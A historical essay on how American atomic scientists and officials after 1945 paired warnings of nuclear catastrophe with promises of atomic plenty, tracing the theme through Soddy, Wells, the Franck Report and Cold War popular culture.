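# Atomic scientists who warned of nuclear catastrophe while promising atomic plenty

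## The people, the physics and the two messages

In the years after 1945, American physicists, chemists and officials warned the public that atomic weapons could destroy a country's great cities overnight and might end civilisation. They also said atomic energy could bring abundant power, medical cures, more food and engineering works on a new scale, a promise of atomic plenty. The best-known of them were the atomic scientists, the physicists and chemists of the wartime bomb project who afterwards spoke or advised publicly on atomic energy. Many of these scientists delivered both messages, sometimes within a page of each other.

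The warning and the promise appeared together in the first public news of the bomb. On 6 August 1945 President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima and threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air". In the same statement he suggested that atomic energy might one day supplement coal, oil and falling water, though only after long research. Six days later the War Department released the official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the Princeton physicist Henry D. Smyth. In the closing chapter, *Chapter XIII. General Summary*, Smyth explained that fission turns only about a tenth of one per cent of uranium's mass into energy. If anyone learned to convert even a few per cent of some common material, he wrote, "civilization would have the means to commit suicide at will". In the next paragraph he turned to peaceful uses. He thought there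 was a good chance of nuclear power for special purposes within ten years, and of radioactive materials that would change research and perhaps the treatment of some diseases. He saw no immediate prospect of atomic cars.

The government's four senior scientific advisers, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, took the same two positions in private. On 17 August Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that they could propose no effective defence against atomic weapons and did not expect anyone to find one. They wrote that national safety could rest only on "making future wars impossible". The four were also preparing a long technical report on the field. Its passages on benefits became public the next year, when Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) quoted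 them in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for international control. In those passages, the advisers thought that neither the supply nor the cost of the basic materials would significantly limit the production of heat and power on the scale of world consumption. They also thought that the greatest benefit might be a treatment for cancer.

A person can consistently believe that a discovery is both very dangerous and very useful. But atomic energy differs from many such discoveries in that the reaction that would run the power stations is the same one that destroyed Hiroshima, and the plants that prepare material for one use can prepare it for the other.

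### One reaction, two uses

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published proof that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, an element only a little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, both refugees from Germany, guessed that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process that physicists soon called fission. Niels Bohr told physicists in the United States about the idea that month, and at a conference in Washington Fermi suggested that a splitting nucleus might also emit neutrons. By the middle of February four American laboratories had reported confirming fission.

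Smyth listed three implications of the discovery: a release of energy, the production of radioactive species, and the possibility of a chain reaction. The post-war promises follow that list quite closely. The energy was to drive power stations. The radioactive species were to serve as radioisotopes, which are radioactive forms of elements that researchers use as tracers and doctors use as sources of radiation. Neither would be available in quantity without the chain reaction, which also made the bomb possible.

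Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends on what happens to its neutrons. A neutron in a lump of uranium can escape through the surface, be absorbed by an impurity, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, or cause a fission that releases more neutrons. If each fission leads to an average of *k* new fissions, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1, runs at a steady rate when *k* equals 1, and grows when *k* is above 1, since one initial fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. With *k* = 2, about 80 generations would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235. In *Chapter II. Statement Of The Problem*, Smyth put the energy from that kilogram at the equivalent of some 20,000 tons of TNT. Neutrons escape through the surface but cause fissions throughout the volume, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of them. At the critical size, the neutrons produced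 just balance those lost.

Natural uranium is poorly suited to this purpose. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits readily when a slow neutron hits it. The wartime project tackled this problem in two ways. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, engineers separated out the uranium-235. This was slow and expensive because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ very little in mass, but nearly pure uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. A bomb needs fast neutrons because the reaction has to happen before the bomb blows itself apart.

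The other approach was to use natural uranium and slow the neutrons down. Fermi and Leo Szilard proposed setting lumps of the uranium in a lattice of graphite, which serves as a "moderator" because neutrons lose speed as they collide repeatedly with its light nuclei. Slow neutrons split the rare uranium-235 nuclei often enough to keep the reaction going, and the operators hold *k* at 1 with materials that absorb neutrons. Such a device is called a reactor, or in the 1940s a "pile".

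Many of the neutrons in a pile end up in uranium-238, and there they make something new:

uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can extract it from the used metal without separating isotopes. It is also about as good a bomb material as pure uranium-235. Any reactor that contains uranium-238 therefore makes a nuclear explosive while it makes heat. Thorium, a metal somewhat more abundant than uranium, cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but as Barnard and colleagues pointed out in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a reactor that starts with enough uranium can turn thorium into another explosive, the isotope uranium-233. Uranium-235, plutonium-239 and uranium-233 are the fissile materials, and each can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor.

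Scientists considered the military and industrial uses together from early on. Before the United States entered the war, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* listed power for submarines and other ships alongside violently explosive bombs among the possible military uses of a chain reaction. In practice, the bomb was easier to achieve. A reactor built for plutonium can run cool and discard its heat, as the wartime reactors at Hanford in Washington state did. A power station has to run hot, which Smyth called very much more difficult. A country that pursued both at once could expect to have bomb material well before it had atomic electricity.

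The overlap between peaceful and military atomic energy was the central difficulty for anyone trying to keep the benefits and ban the weapons. In the opening section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard and colleagues called the two kinds of development "interchangeable and interdependent" through much of their course. They argued that if each nation ran its own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, its neighbours could rely only on its good faith, and their fear of a secret violation would be a reason to violate first. TIME's *Twelve Points* told magazine readers more bluntly that the materials in atomic-energy plants "could easily be converted into bombs", which was too strong as a general statement. A bomb needs enough purified fissile material for a critical mass, and a design that brings it together very fast, which Smyth described as one of the hardest problems of the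 whole project. Much of the peaceful work, such as tracing a radioisotope through a living plant or a patient, does not provide the material for a weapon.

### Who warned and who promised

The atomic scientists were never united. In June 1945 two groups of them gave the government opposite advice on how to use the bomb, and attributing a single view to "the scientists" after that risks misrepresenting them.

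The laboratory scientists worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the cover name for the University of Chicago branch of the project, where Fermi's team had built the first reactor. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to demonstrate the weapon to the world in an uninhabited place before any use on Japan, and said the peacetime benefits depended on ending the nuclear threat. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, chaired the committee of seven. Szilard was a member, as was Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text. These three mainly warned of the danger. Another member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, is harder to classify. He co-discovered plutonium and, according to Argonne National Laboratory's history of the Chicago work, later chaired the agency that ran the American atomic programme.

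Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence were advisers much closer to the decision. They formed the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which Stimson had created in May 1945, with Truman's approval, to make recommendations on wartime controls, publicity and post-war policy. Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. Compton headed the Chicago project, so he was in effect the superior of Franck and his colleagues. He attached a note to the Franck Report complaining that they had ignored the lives the bomb might save, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), dated 16 June, the four urged the government to tell its allies, including the Soviet Union, about the bomb before using it. However, they could think of no technical demonstration likely to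 end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee sided with them on 21 June.

It is unclear how much the advice counted. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the bomb project, later recalled that the Interim Committee existed less to give advice than to show the public that soldiers had not decided alone. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the remark, along with Compton's impression that the use of the bomb was a foregone conclusion from the start. The advisers did, however, give both warnings and promises about the future of atomic energy, and Oppenheimer continued to do so for years. In the summer of 1953, he wondered in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* how the bomb would look in the light of history, "if indeed there is to be history".

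Three officials matter most. David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and dam-building agency, chaired the board that wrote the 1946 control plan. He both warned of catastrophe and promised benefits, which the plan offered as an incentive to accept control. Lewis Strauss, a financier who headed the atomic programme for most of the 1950s, mainly promised benefits. President Dwight Eisenhower did both in a single speech in December 1953, when he launched the Atoms for Peace programme. None of the three was a scientist, so their forecasts should not be attributed to the scientists.

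Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, belongs in a separate category. He pressed for the hydrogen bomb when Oppenheimer and other advisers opposed a crash programme to build it, and he later became the leading promoter of using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals. His warnings were mainly about the danger of falling behind the Soviet Union in weapons.

Most Americans got their atomic forecasts from newspapers, and journalists usually made bolder predictions than their sources did. William L. Laurence of the *New York Times*, whom the War Department had hired in 1945 to write about the Manhattan Project from the inside, wrote vividly about both ruin and abundance. David Dietz, science editor of the Scripps-Howard newspapers, mainly promised abundance.

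### The institutions and a chronology

After the war the laboratory scientists built their own organisations. Rabinowitch, the physicist John Simpson and Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in the autumn of 1945. Its "Doomsday Clock" appeared on the cover in 1947, first set at seven minutes to midnight, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists a few months later, lobbied for the movement. Its founding purpose included both messages. The Federation's *Our History* gives the goal as international control of atomic energy and "its devotion to peaceful uses". By 1948 the Federation had nearly 2,500 members.

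The government's atomic work passed to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946 after the Federation and others had campaigned against military control. The AEC made the country's nuclear weapons and also promoted reactors and radioisotopes, so the same officials were responsible for both the danger and the hoped-for benefits. The General Advisory Committee (GAC), which Oppenheimer chaired from 1947 to 1952, gave the AEC scientific advice. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) explains that, by law, the committee had nine civilian members, all appointed by the President, who chose their own chairman and met at least four times a year. The law let the members decide which questions to consider.

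| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 1945 | Franck's committee at Chicago completes its report |
| 16 to 21 June 1945 | The Scientific Panel advises direct military use of the bomb, and the Interim Committee agrees |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test the first atomic bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 12 August 1945 | The War Department releases the Smyth Report |
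| November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for international control; scientists found the Federation |
| December 1945 | The *Bulletin* publishes its first issue |
| March 1946 | Lilienthal's board completes its control plan |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| January 1947 | The AEC takes over the atomic programme from the army |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
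| November 1952 | The United States tests its first full-scale hydrogen device |
| December 1953 | Eisenhower proposes Atoms for Peace at the United Nations |
| 1957 | The AEC begins Project Plowshare, its programme of peaceful nuclear explosions |
| December 1961 | First Plowshare detonation |
| May 1973 | Last Plowshare detonation |
| October 1974 | President Gerald Ford signs the law that abolishes the AEC |
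| 1975 to 1977 | Project Plowshare ends |

Official accounts disagree about when Plowshare began and ended. The U.S. Department of Energy dates its start to 1957, but the department's own summary, *Plowshare Program*, dates the programme from 1958 through 1975. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* dates its end to 1977. The 1977 date probably marks the programme's formal closure, four years after its last explosion.

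## Images of destruction and renewal in atomic culture

More than thirty years before Hahn and Strassmann split uranium, scientists, novelists and newspapers were predicting both a planet ruined by atomic energy and one perfected by it. They based these predictions on radioactivity, which releases energy from atoms slowly and which nobody knew how to speed up. The atomic scientists of 1945 therefore spoke to a public that had already heard both predictions. Historians disagree about why the two appeared together.

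### Soddy's lever and Soddy's garden

Late in 1901 the English chemist Frederick Soddy and the New Zealand-born physicist Ernest Rutherford, working in Montreal, found that an atom gives off radiation when it turns into an atom of a different element. Soddy blurted out that this was transmutation, the old name for the alchemists' attempt to turn lead into gold. Rutherford told him to avoid the word because "they'll have our heads off as alchemists", as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012). Within two years Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde in Paris had measured the energy that radium gives off, which was about a million times what an equal weight of any known explosive could release.

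In 1903 Soddy described both the promise and the danger of atomic energy. That May he told readers of a British magazine that radioactivity pointed to "inexhaustible" power. The same year he called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission and the forty years of discussion before it. About 1904, in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, he said that a man with his hand on the lever controlling the release of this energy would have "a weapon by which he could destroy the Earth if he chose".

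The image of the garden appeared in Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), the printed version of a series of popular lectures. He showed his audience a bottle holding about a pound of uranium oxide, worth about £1, and told them it contained the energy of some 900 tons of coal. A ton of uranium could light London for a year. Releasing the energy would require making the atoms break down faster than they do in nature, which meant transmuting an element at will. Soddy admitted that scientists had "no hint of how even to begin the quest".

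In the last chapter he let himself speculate. Alchemists had credited the philosopher's stone with the power to transmute metals and also to prolong life. Soddy thought this oddly apt, since transmutation now looked like the key to the energy that all life depends on, and he wondered whether the legend had come down from a forgotten race that had mastered the atom. Such people could have thawed the poles, explored space and made "the whole world one smiling Garden of Eden". Then "a single mistake" could have thrown them back into savagery, and the biblical Fall of Man might be the story of that calamity. Only two sentences separate the garden from the mistake. (In a later edition Soddy cut the mistake and left the cause of the collapse unknown.)

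Both the warning and the promise spread. In New Zealand, the Nelson Evening Mail's *Radio Activity* (1909) repeated his hopes for a world that would "throb with new force". Radium also frightened people for reasons unrelated to explosions. In January 1904 the *Morning Leader* quoted a Monsieur Danyaz, who had no doubt that a kilogram of it could kill the population of Paris if they came close enough. The World Socialist Movement's *Fifty Years Before the Atom Bomb* reprints the report.

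By 1915, with Europe at war, Soddy had come to think that atomic energy might avert a fuel shortage but would more probably lead to annihilation. Sclove (1989), in *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, describes him giving this warning to lay audiences. Soddy estimated that a pound of matter held as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite, and he wanted nations to learn to live without war before anyone found out how to release it.

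### Wells's novel and Rutherford's moonshine

H. G. Wells dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's work, and a Scientific American review in May 1914 traced its "atomic bomb" to Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium*. In the first chapter, a scientist named Holsten discovers how to release atomic energy in 1933. War breaks out in 1956. As Lynskey recounts in *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb* (2025), Wells misunderstood radioactive half-life, so his bombs, made from an invented element called Carolinum, keep exploding indefinitely. They destroy the world's great cities. The shock leads the survivors to form a world government, which takes control of all the Carolinum and abolishes war.

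Soddy had put the catastrophe after the garden, but Wells put it first and made it the event that makes utopia possible. The *Spectator*'s unimpressed reviewer remarked that Wells was in the habit of scrapping civilisation every two years or so. Wells partly agreed, writing in 1934 that believing in "spontaneous waves of sanity" might be one of his besetting weaknesses.

Rutherford thought all of this premature. He had toyed with the idea himself in 1903, when he suggested to a colleague that a proper detonator might set off a wave of disintegration and turn the whole globe into helium, but he spent most of the next thirty years discouraging such talk. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, physicists at his Cambridge laboratory, split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and a newspaper promised the complete abolition of "irksome manual labour". In September 1933 Rutherford told the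 British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine".

The figures supported Rutherford's remark. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million did so. Even if each proton had carried just 20,000 electron volts, the experimenters would have spent more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got back. The remark covered only the means then available, though people later read it more broadly. Badash and colleagues report that Rutherford hedged in private and eventually in public. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear transformations might one day matter to the nation's defence. In 1936 he told an audience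 that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if anyone could produce them using little energy.

Sceptics who doubted that anyone could release atomic energy had to give up both the prospect of catastrophe and the promise of plenty, including thawed poles. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, accepted this quite cheerfully. He blamed Soddy for raising the "hobgoblin" of dangerous atomic energies and trusted that the Creator had built "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". He argued that most elements were already in their most stable state and that those which might release energy by breaking up made up less than one per cent of all matter. One per cent of the earth's crust is still a great deal of material, as Badash and colleagues point out, and Millikan left out the energy that light atoms release when they fuse.

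Szilard had read Wells's novel in 1932 and had taken it as fiction. Rutherford's remark the next year bothered him enough that he began looking for a way to prove it wrong. While walking in London, he thought of a chain reaction in an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed. From the spring of 1934 he filed British patents on the idea, although he guessed wrongly that beryllium would work. He assigned the chain-reaction patent to the Admiralty to prevent its publication. He later said he wanted it kept secret because he knew from reading Wells what it would mean.

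### Weart's explanation from alchemy

Weart argues that every main theme linking atoms with doom and paradise was circulating decades before atomic bombs or power stations existed, so people did not learn the association from either. He identifies four themes: the white city of the future, the destroyed planet, the ray that transforms whatever it touches, and the monster. He thinks much older images entered discussions of atoms through Soddy's word "transmutation".

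Alchemical writers commonly described transmutation as a process in which base matter had to die and rot before it could rise again as something pure. A person who thinks of atomic energy as transmutation may therefore find it natural that the same process should wreck the world and renew it. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quoted from *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the first version of his argument, Weart called nuclear energy the "modern arcanum", using an alchemist's word for a deep secret. He said it had come to stand for many ideas about personal, social and cosmic destruction and rebirth.

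Weart's best evidence is that these images predate the discovery of radioactivity. The French chemist Marcellin Berthelot had promised that by the year 2000 the earth would be a garden with limitless energy, and Weart thinks many of Soddy's declarations could have come straight from Berthelot. In 1893 the organisers of the Chicago world's fair built an actual "White City", lit at night by the new electric lamps. Lynskey points to an equally early image of doom in *The Crack of Doom*, an 1895 novel by the Northern Irish writer Robert Cromie, whose villain plans to blow up the planet with the energy locked inside matter. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity a year later. Weart compares the way people attach such images to facts with the supposed discovery of canals on Mars. Astronomers looking at a blurred disk saw faint lines, and a few of them, who already expected advanced civilisations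 to build enormous engineering works, saw a planet-wide irrigation system.

This is good evidence that the images were older than the physics, but weaker evidence that alchemy joined them. Weart opens his book with a tale of a scientist who dreams of a white city, builds a monstrous weapon, devastates the earth and emerges from the ruins cured of his madness. He says he assembled it from countless familiar stories, and a composite of their common elements is bound to look like a single legend. The *Physics Today* reviewer of *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* admired the book but wanted someone to connect the images with the political history of nuclear production.

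The pairing of catastrophe and plenty can also be explained without alchemy. Anyone who learns that matter holds enormous energy can work out that a sudden release would be an explosion and a slow one would be a fuel. The British chemist William Ramsay made this point in 1911. He said radium would make an "undreamt-of explosive" if it gave up its energy as fast as gun-cotton does, and a useful source of power if chemists could control the rate. He warned his audience not to hope for too much, because there was so little radium. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington, discussing what keeps the stars hot, wondered whether people would one day use the energy in atoms for the well-being of the human race "or for its suicide".

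The pairing of destruction and renewal may need little explanation, but the exaggeration needs more. Nothing in the measurements of 1903 implied that a garden would cover the earth or that one man could blow up the planet. Weart's account explains the exaggeration better than Ramsay's arithmetic does. People had a very large figure for the energy in atoms and no idea how to use that energy, so they filled in the rest from stories they already knew.

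### Boyer's explanation from fear

In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the American historian Paul Boyer asks why Americans took so eagerly to atomic utopias straight after Hiroshima, and is less concerned with where the images came from. He titled that part of the book "Anodyne to Terror", an anodyne being a painkiller, and one of its chapters deals with the "psychological function" of the visions. On this account, people who had just learned that one aircraft could destroy a city seized on atomic cars and cancer cures because the hope made the fear easier to live with.

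The fear certainly came first. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* recounts that on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, a radio broadcaster told listeners that "we have created a Frankenstein". This supports Boyer on the timing, and it also fits Weart's view, since the broadcaster immediately drew on a story from 1818.

William Laurence of the *New York Times* was the only journalist at the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945. In the account he published that September, he compared the sight to being present at the Creation and found it full of both promise and foreboding. He seems to have felt both at once. He was hardly a neutral witness, because he was working for the War Department and had been writing excitedly about atomic energy since before the war.

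Within months of the bombing, comic-book publishers were selling images of both atomic destruction and atomic renewal. The January 1946 cover of *Picture News* carried the question of whether the atom would blow the world apart, along with a warning from the playwright George Bernard Shaw that it probably would if people were not careful. In another comic of the time, children read that atomic energy, in the hands of "the peace-loving nations of the Earth", would help to build a new and far more wonderful world. Donald Duck built an atomic bomb that only made people's hair fall out, and he got rich by selling them a tonic to restore it. Children could laugh at radiation sickness in this story, which offered a different kind of relief than the promise of utopia did.

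Ten years after Hiroshima, the magazine *Look* printed the line that historians quote most often: "Our generation lives between Hell and Utopia." They usually credit it to the popular science writer David O. Woodbury, but it appears in the introduction above his byline, so an editor may well have written it. Woodbury (1955) began *The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom* with results that researchers had already achieved. Surgeons in Boston had found a brain tumour with a radioactive tracer and a Geiger counter. Agronomists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had irradiated oat seeds and in two years had bred a strain immune to rust, a fungus that had recently ruined 40 per cent of the crop from Texas to Iowa. He conceded that atomic power could not yet compete with coal and oil.

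Woodbury foresaw atomic aircraft, very cheap gasoline, an end to cancer, and teeth that do not decay. He predicted that a truckload of hydrogen-bomb fuel would dig a Panama Canal, and that engineers would melt the polar ice, reshape the land and set off to explore the solar system. In 1909, Soddy had imagined a lost race that thawed the poles, transformed the continents and voyaged into space. Woodbury may never have read Soddy, but he was clearly drawing on a common stock of images. Fear of the hydrogen bomb cannot explain the origin of those images, which existed 43 years before the first such bomb.

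Two animated films for children, Sutherland Productions' *A Is for Atom* (1953), sponsored by General Electric, and Walt Disney's *Our Friend the Atom* (1957), first frighten viewers and then reassure them. According to the study *A is for atom*, named after the first film, both show billowing mushroom clouds, and then a calm narrator says that moral people can control this force. Glowing cities and abundant farms follow. Disney's animators drew the atom as a genie who holds "both the powers of creation and destruction", and Sutherland's drew it as a giant who is by turns warrior, engineer, farmer and healer.

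The hopeful scenes fit Boyer's account well, because they come as an answer to the bomb. But a filmmaker chose to soothe the audience with them, which is different from the audience soothing itself. General Electric had commercial reasons to want children to like atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Commission was running a publicity campaign for the peaceful atom in the same years, so some of what looks like a frightened public comforting itself was advertising.

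*A is for atom* offers another explanation, that the films revive the Puritan settlers' dream of a new Eden in America. It reads the title as a reversal of the Fall, with the atom replacing the apple of the child's alphabet. This may explain some of the scenery in American films, but not where the atomic garden came from, since Soddy grew up in Sussex and Berthelot was French.

Boyer's account has a similar limit, because Soddy imagined his garden when there was no bomb to fear. A version of the idea does fit him, though, because he was answering an older fear. Physicists of his day taught that the sun and the earth were slowly running down towards a cold death, and economists worried that coal would run out first. Soddy wrote that their conclusions had deepened "the existing gloom", and he presented radium as a "message of hope".

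### Whether images cause beliefs

Weart says that the images have had a surprising influence on history, which is a stronger claim than saying that people used them to express hopes and fears they already had. The best evidence that an image helped produce a belief is Soddy's own discovery of transmutation. In lectures at McGill University in Montreal in 1900, he had dismissed alchemy as a "mental aberration". The next year he learned that atoms might have parts, and that one astronomer thought elements were changing into one another inside stars. He went back to the history of alchemy and, in an unpublished paper, named transmutation as the one ultimate goal of chemistry. Sclove argues that Soddy finished the paper before he and Rutherford began work on thorium in October 1901, and that he recognised transmutation quickly because he was already hoping to find it.

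Sclove admits that the evidence for this order of events is not conclusive, and earlier historians had assumed that the paper came afterwards. Even if he is right, the image had only a limited influence. Soddy reached his conclusion because the gas from the thorium would not react with powerful reagents, which meant that it was a different element. Rutherford accepted the same result but disliked the word "transmutation".

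Belief in useful atomic energy lagged far behind its imagery. By the 1920s, Weart notes, schoolchildren knew the cliché that a bottle of uranium could drive a steamship across an ocean. Yet in 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote useful atomic energy seemed. When Frisch told him about fission in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed that they had all been fools. Badash and colleagues found that in forty years of public speculation only Szilard seems to have thought seriously about a chain reaction, although the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had mentioned the principle in 1934.

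Science-fiction writers knew these images well, but Theodore Sturgeon wrote in 1946 that practically all of them had been scared of atomic energy on humanity's behalf and for themselves only "in a delicious drawing room sort of way", because they could not imagine it happening to anyone but posterity. Berger (1976), in *The Triumph of Prophecy*, checked this account against the stories and found that they supported it. Isaac Asimov put atomic power thousands of years in the future. In 1944 Cleve Cartmill described a uranium bomb so accurately that security agents visited him and his editor, but he had set the story on another planet.

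Szilard's patent suggests that an image can influence action once there is a physical reason to take it seriously. He read Wells's novel in 1932 and did nothing in response, but after he thought of a mechanism, the novel's burning cities gave him a reason to keep it secret, years before most physicists saw any need to. There is no comparable evidence for the comics and films. *A is for atom* credits such films with helping to create a generation that viewed atomic energy favourably, but it examines only what the films showed. Children who watched a genie promise bigger harvests may have remembered the mushroom cloud instead.

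The order of events is another difficulty for the alchemical reading. In a story of death and rebirth, destruction comes first and renewal depends on it. Wells told that story, but Soddy reversed the order, and most people who spoke about the atom after 1945 treated ruin and plenty as alternatives between which the world still had to choose. Woodbury, for example, ended his article by writing that the wonders he had listed were dreams but not fantasies, and that "only war" could prevent them.

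## Atomic benefits made conditional on peace

In 1955 Woodbury wrote that only war could prevent the wonders on his list. Chicago scientists had made the same argument ten years earlier, before anyone had tested a bomb. They thought atomic plenty was real but that nobody could safely have it until nations had brought atomic war under control. On this view, the warning and the promise are consistent, because the danger is the reason the benefits have to wait.

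Scientists hoped for atomic benefits before they made them conditional on peace. In November 1944 a committee at the Metallurgical Laboratory, with Fermi and Franck among its members, finished a prospectus on "nucleonics", its word for nuclear research and industry as a whole. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, quotes the prospectus's description of the field as "the fulfillment of the old dream of transmutation of elements", which is very close to Soddy. The chairman, Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, compared the coming boom to the one that wartime spending had given aviation. He thought it would be impossible to stop scientists from tackling the field "feverishly" after the war. The committee expected university laboratories, military work for the government and an independent industry to grow up side by side. Its members also hoped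 for international regulation of atomic weapons, but they planned for the country to build the industry with or without it.

### Why Franck's committee wanted control

By June 1945, Franck and colleagues were putting the danger first. They began by stating that nuclear power differed from other developments in physics only in its "staggering possibilities" for political pressure and sudden destruction. They then considered how the United States might protect itself without an international agreement.

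They argued that secrecy could not last because the basic facts were common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly everything, French scientists would catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the essentials in 1940. After the war, the American scientists would scatter to universities and continue closely related work. Trying to monopolize uranium ore would not help either. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but Czechoslovakia had old mines, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, probably had large reserves of its own. Americans also could not rely on building more bombs than anyone else. A rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them off together.

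The committee estimated the damage such an attack could do. In ten years, a bomb might contain 20 kilograms of fissile material, split 6 per cent of it, release as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. This forecast was too cautious, since the Trinity test released about that much energy five weeks later. Larger bombs, still weighing less than a ton, might destroy more than ten square miles each. A country that set aside ten tons of atomic explosive for a surprise attack could therefore hope to destroy all the industry and most of the people in an area of 500 square miles or more. Even that was a low estimate, because on the committee's own figures ten tons would make about 450 of the smaller bombs, enough to destroy more than 1,300 square miles if none of the blasts overlapped.

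The only defence the scientists could think of was to spread American industry and population so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. They admitted the "staggering difficulties" and described the plan mainly to show what the country would face without an agreement. They wrote that the arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judged the report a prescient warning about the spread of nuclear weapons.

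The committee therefore objected to a surprise attack on Japan. International control would require trust, and other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it, and then proposed to abolish it. But if the government thought control was unlikely, Franck and his colleagues advised against even a demonstration, to delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead.

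The committee brought up the benefits when answering an objection about money. Some people might say that Congress and the public would want a return on the huge sums the project had cost, so the government should use the bombs. The committee replied that Americans would support attempts to make the use of such weapons impossible. "Once this is achieved", the plants and the stocks of explosive would become available for power, large engineering works and the mass production of radioisotopes. The money spent on the war would then benefit the peacetime economy.

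In this first version of the condition, bombs and reactors compete for the same plutonium, so the country has to stop needing bombs before it can use the plutonium as fuel. The committee was too optimistic about the plants, though, because the Hanford reactors ran too cool to drive a power station as they stood.

### Rationing the ore or counting every pound

Franck and his colleagues outlined two methods of international control, which nations could use separately or together. The simpler method was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international board would live at the mines, and the board would allot each country too little uranium to separate fissile isotopes on a large scale.

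Rationing would also rule out atomic power. The committee accepted this calmly because a small supply of uranium could still produce enough radioisotopes to revolutionise their use in industry and science. Rationing would "not eliminate the main benefits which nucleonics promises to bring to mankind". So these seven scientists did not count electricity among the main benefits, and they thought the world could give it up if safety required it.

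If nations trusted each other more, they could also keep atomic electricity. They could mine and process as much uranium as they liked while the board kept an exact account of every pound. The committee saw that thorium would complicate this accounting. Once reactors could turn thorium into fissile material, an operator could use one pound of fissile material repeatedly to make more, and the uranium accounts would no longer show how much fissile material existed. The board might have to control thorium as well, although the metal already had commercial uses.

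Good accounts would not stop a country from building up a large stock of fissile material, leaving the agreement and quickly turning the stock into bombs. The committee mentioned denaturing as a safeguard against this. Denaturing means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element so that it still fuels a reactor but makes a poor bomb. In the original text, the scientists added that a country could undo the mixing with a purification process that would take two or three years to develop. The edited text of Franck and colleagues that later circulated omits this qualification, which makes denaturing look like a more complete solution than the committee thought it was.

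### What the censors removed in 1946

In January 1946, when the Chicago scientists were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy, Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the Franck Report. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that the Manhattan Project's office sent back eight changes in February and that the *Bulletin* printed a censored version in May.

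The censors made some of the changes for technical reasons. They struck out references to thorium, probably because General Groves had been secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. The committee had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket bomb, and the censors changed "million" to "thousand", perhaps because readers might have taken the higher figure as a hint about the hydrogen bomb.

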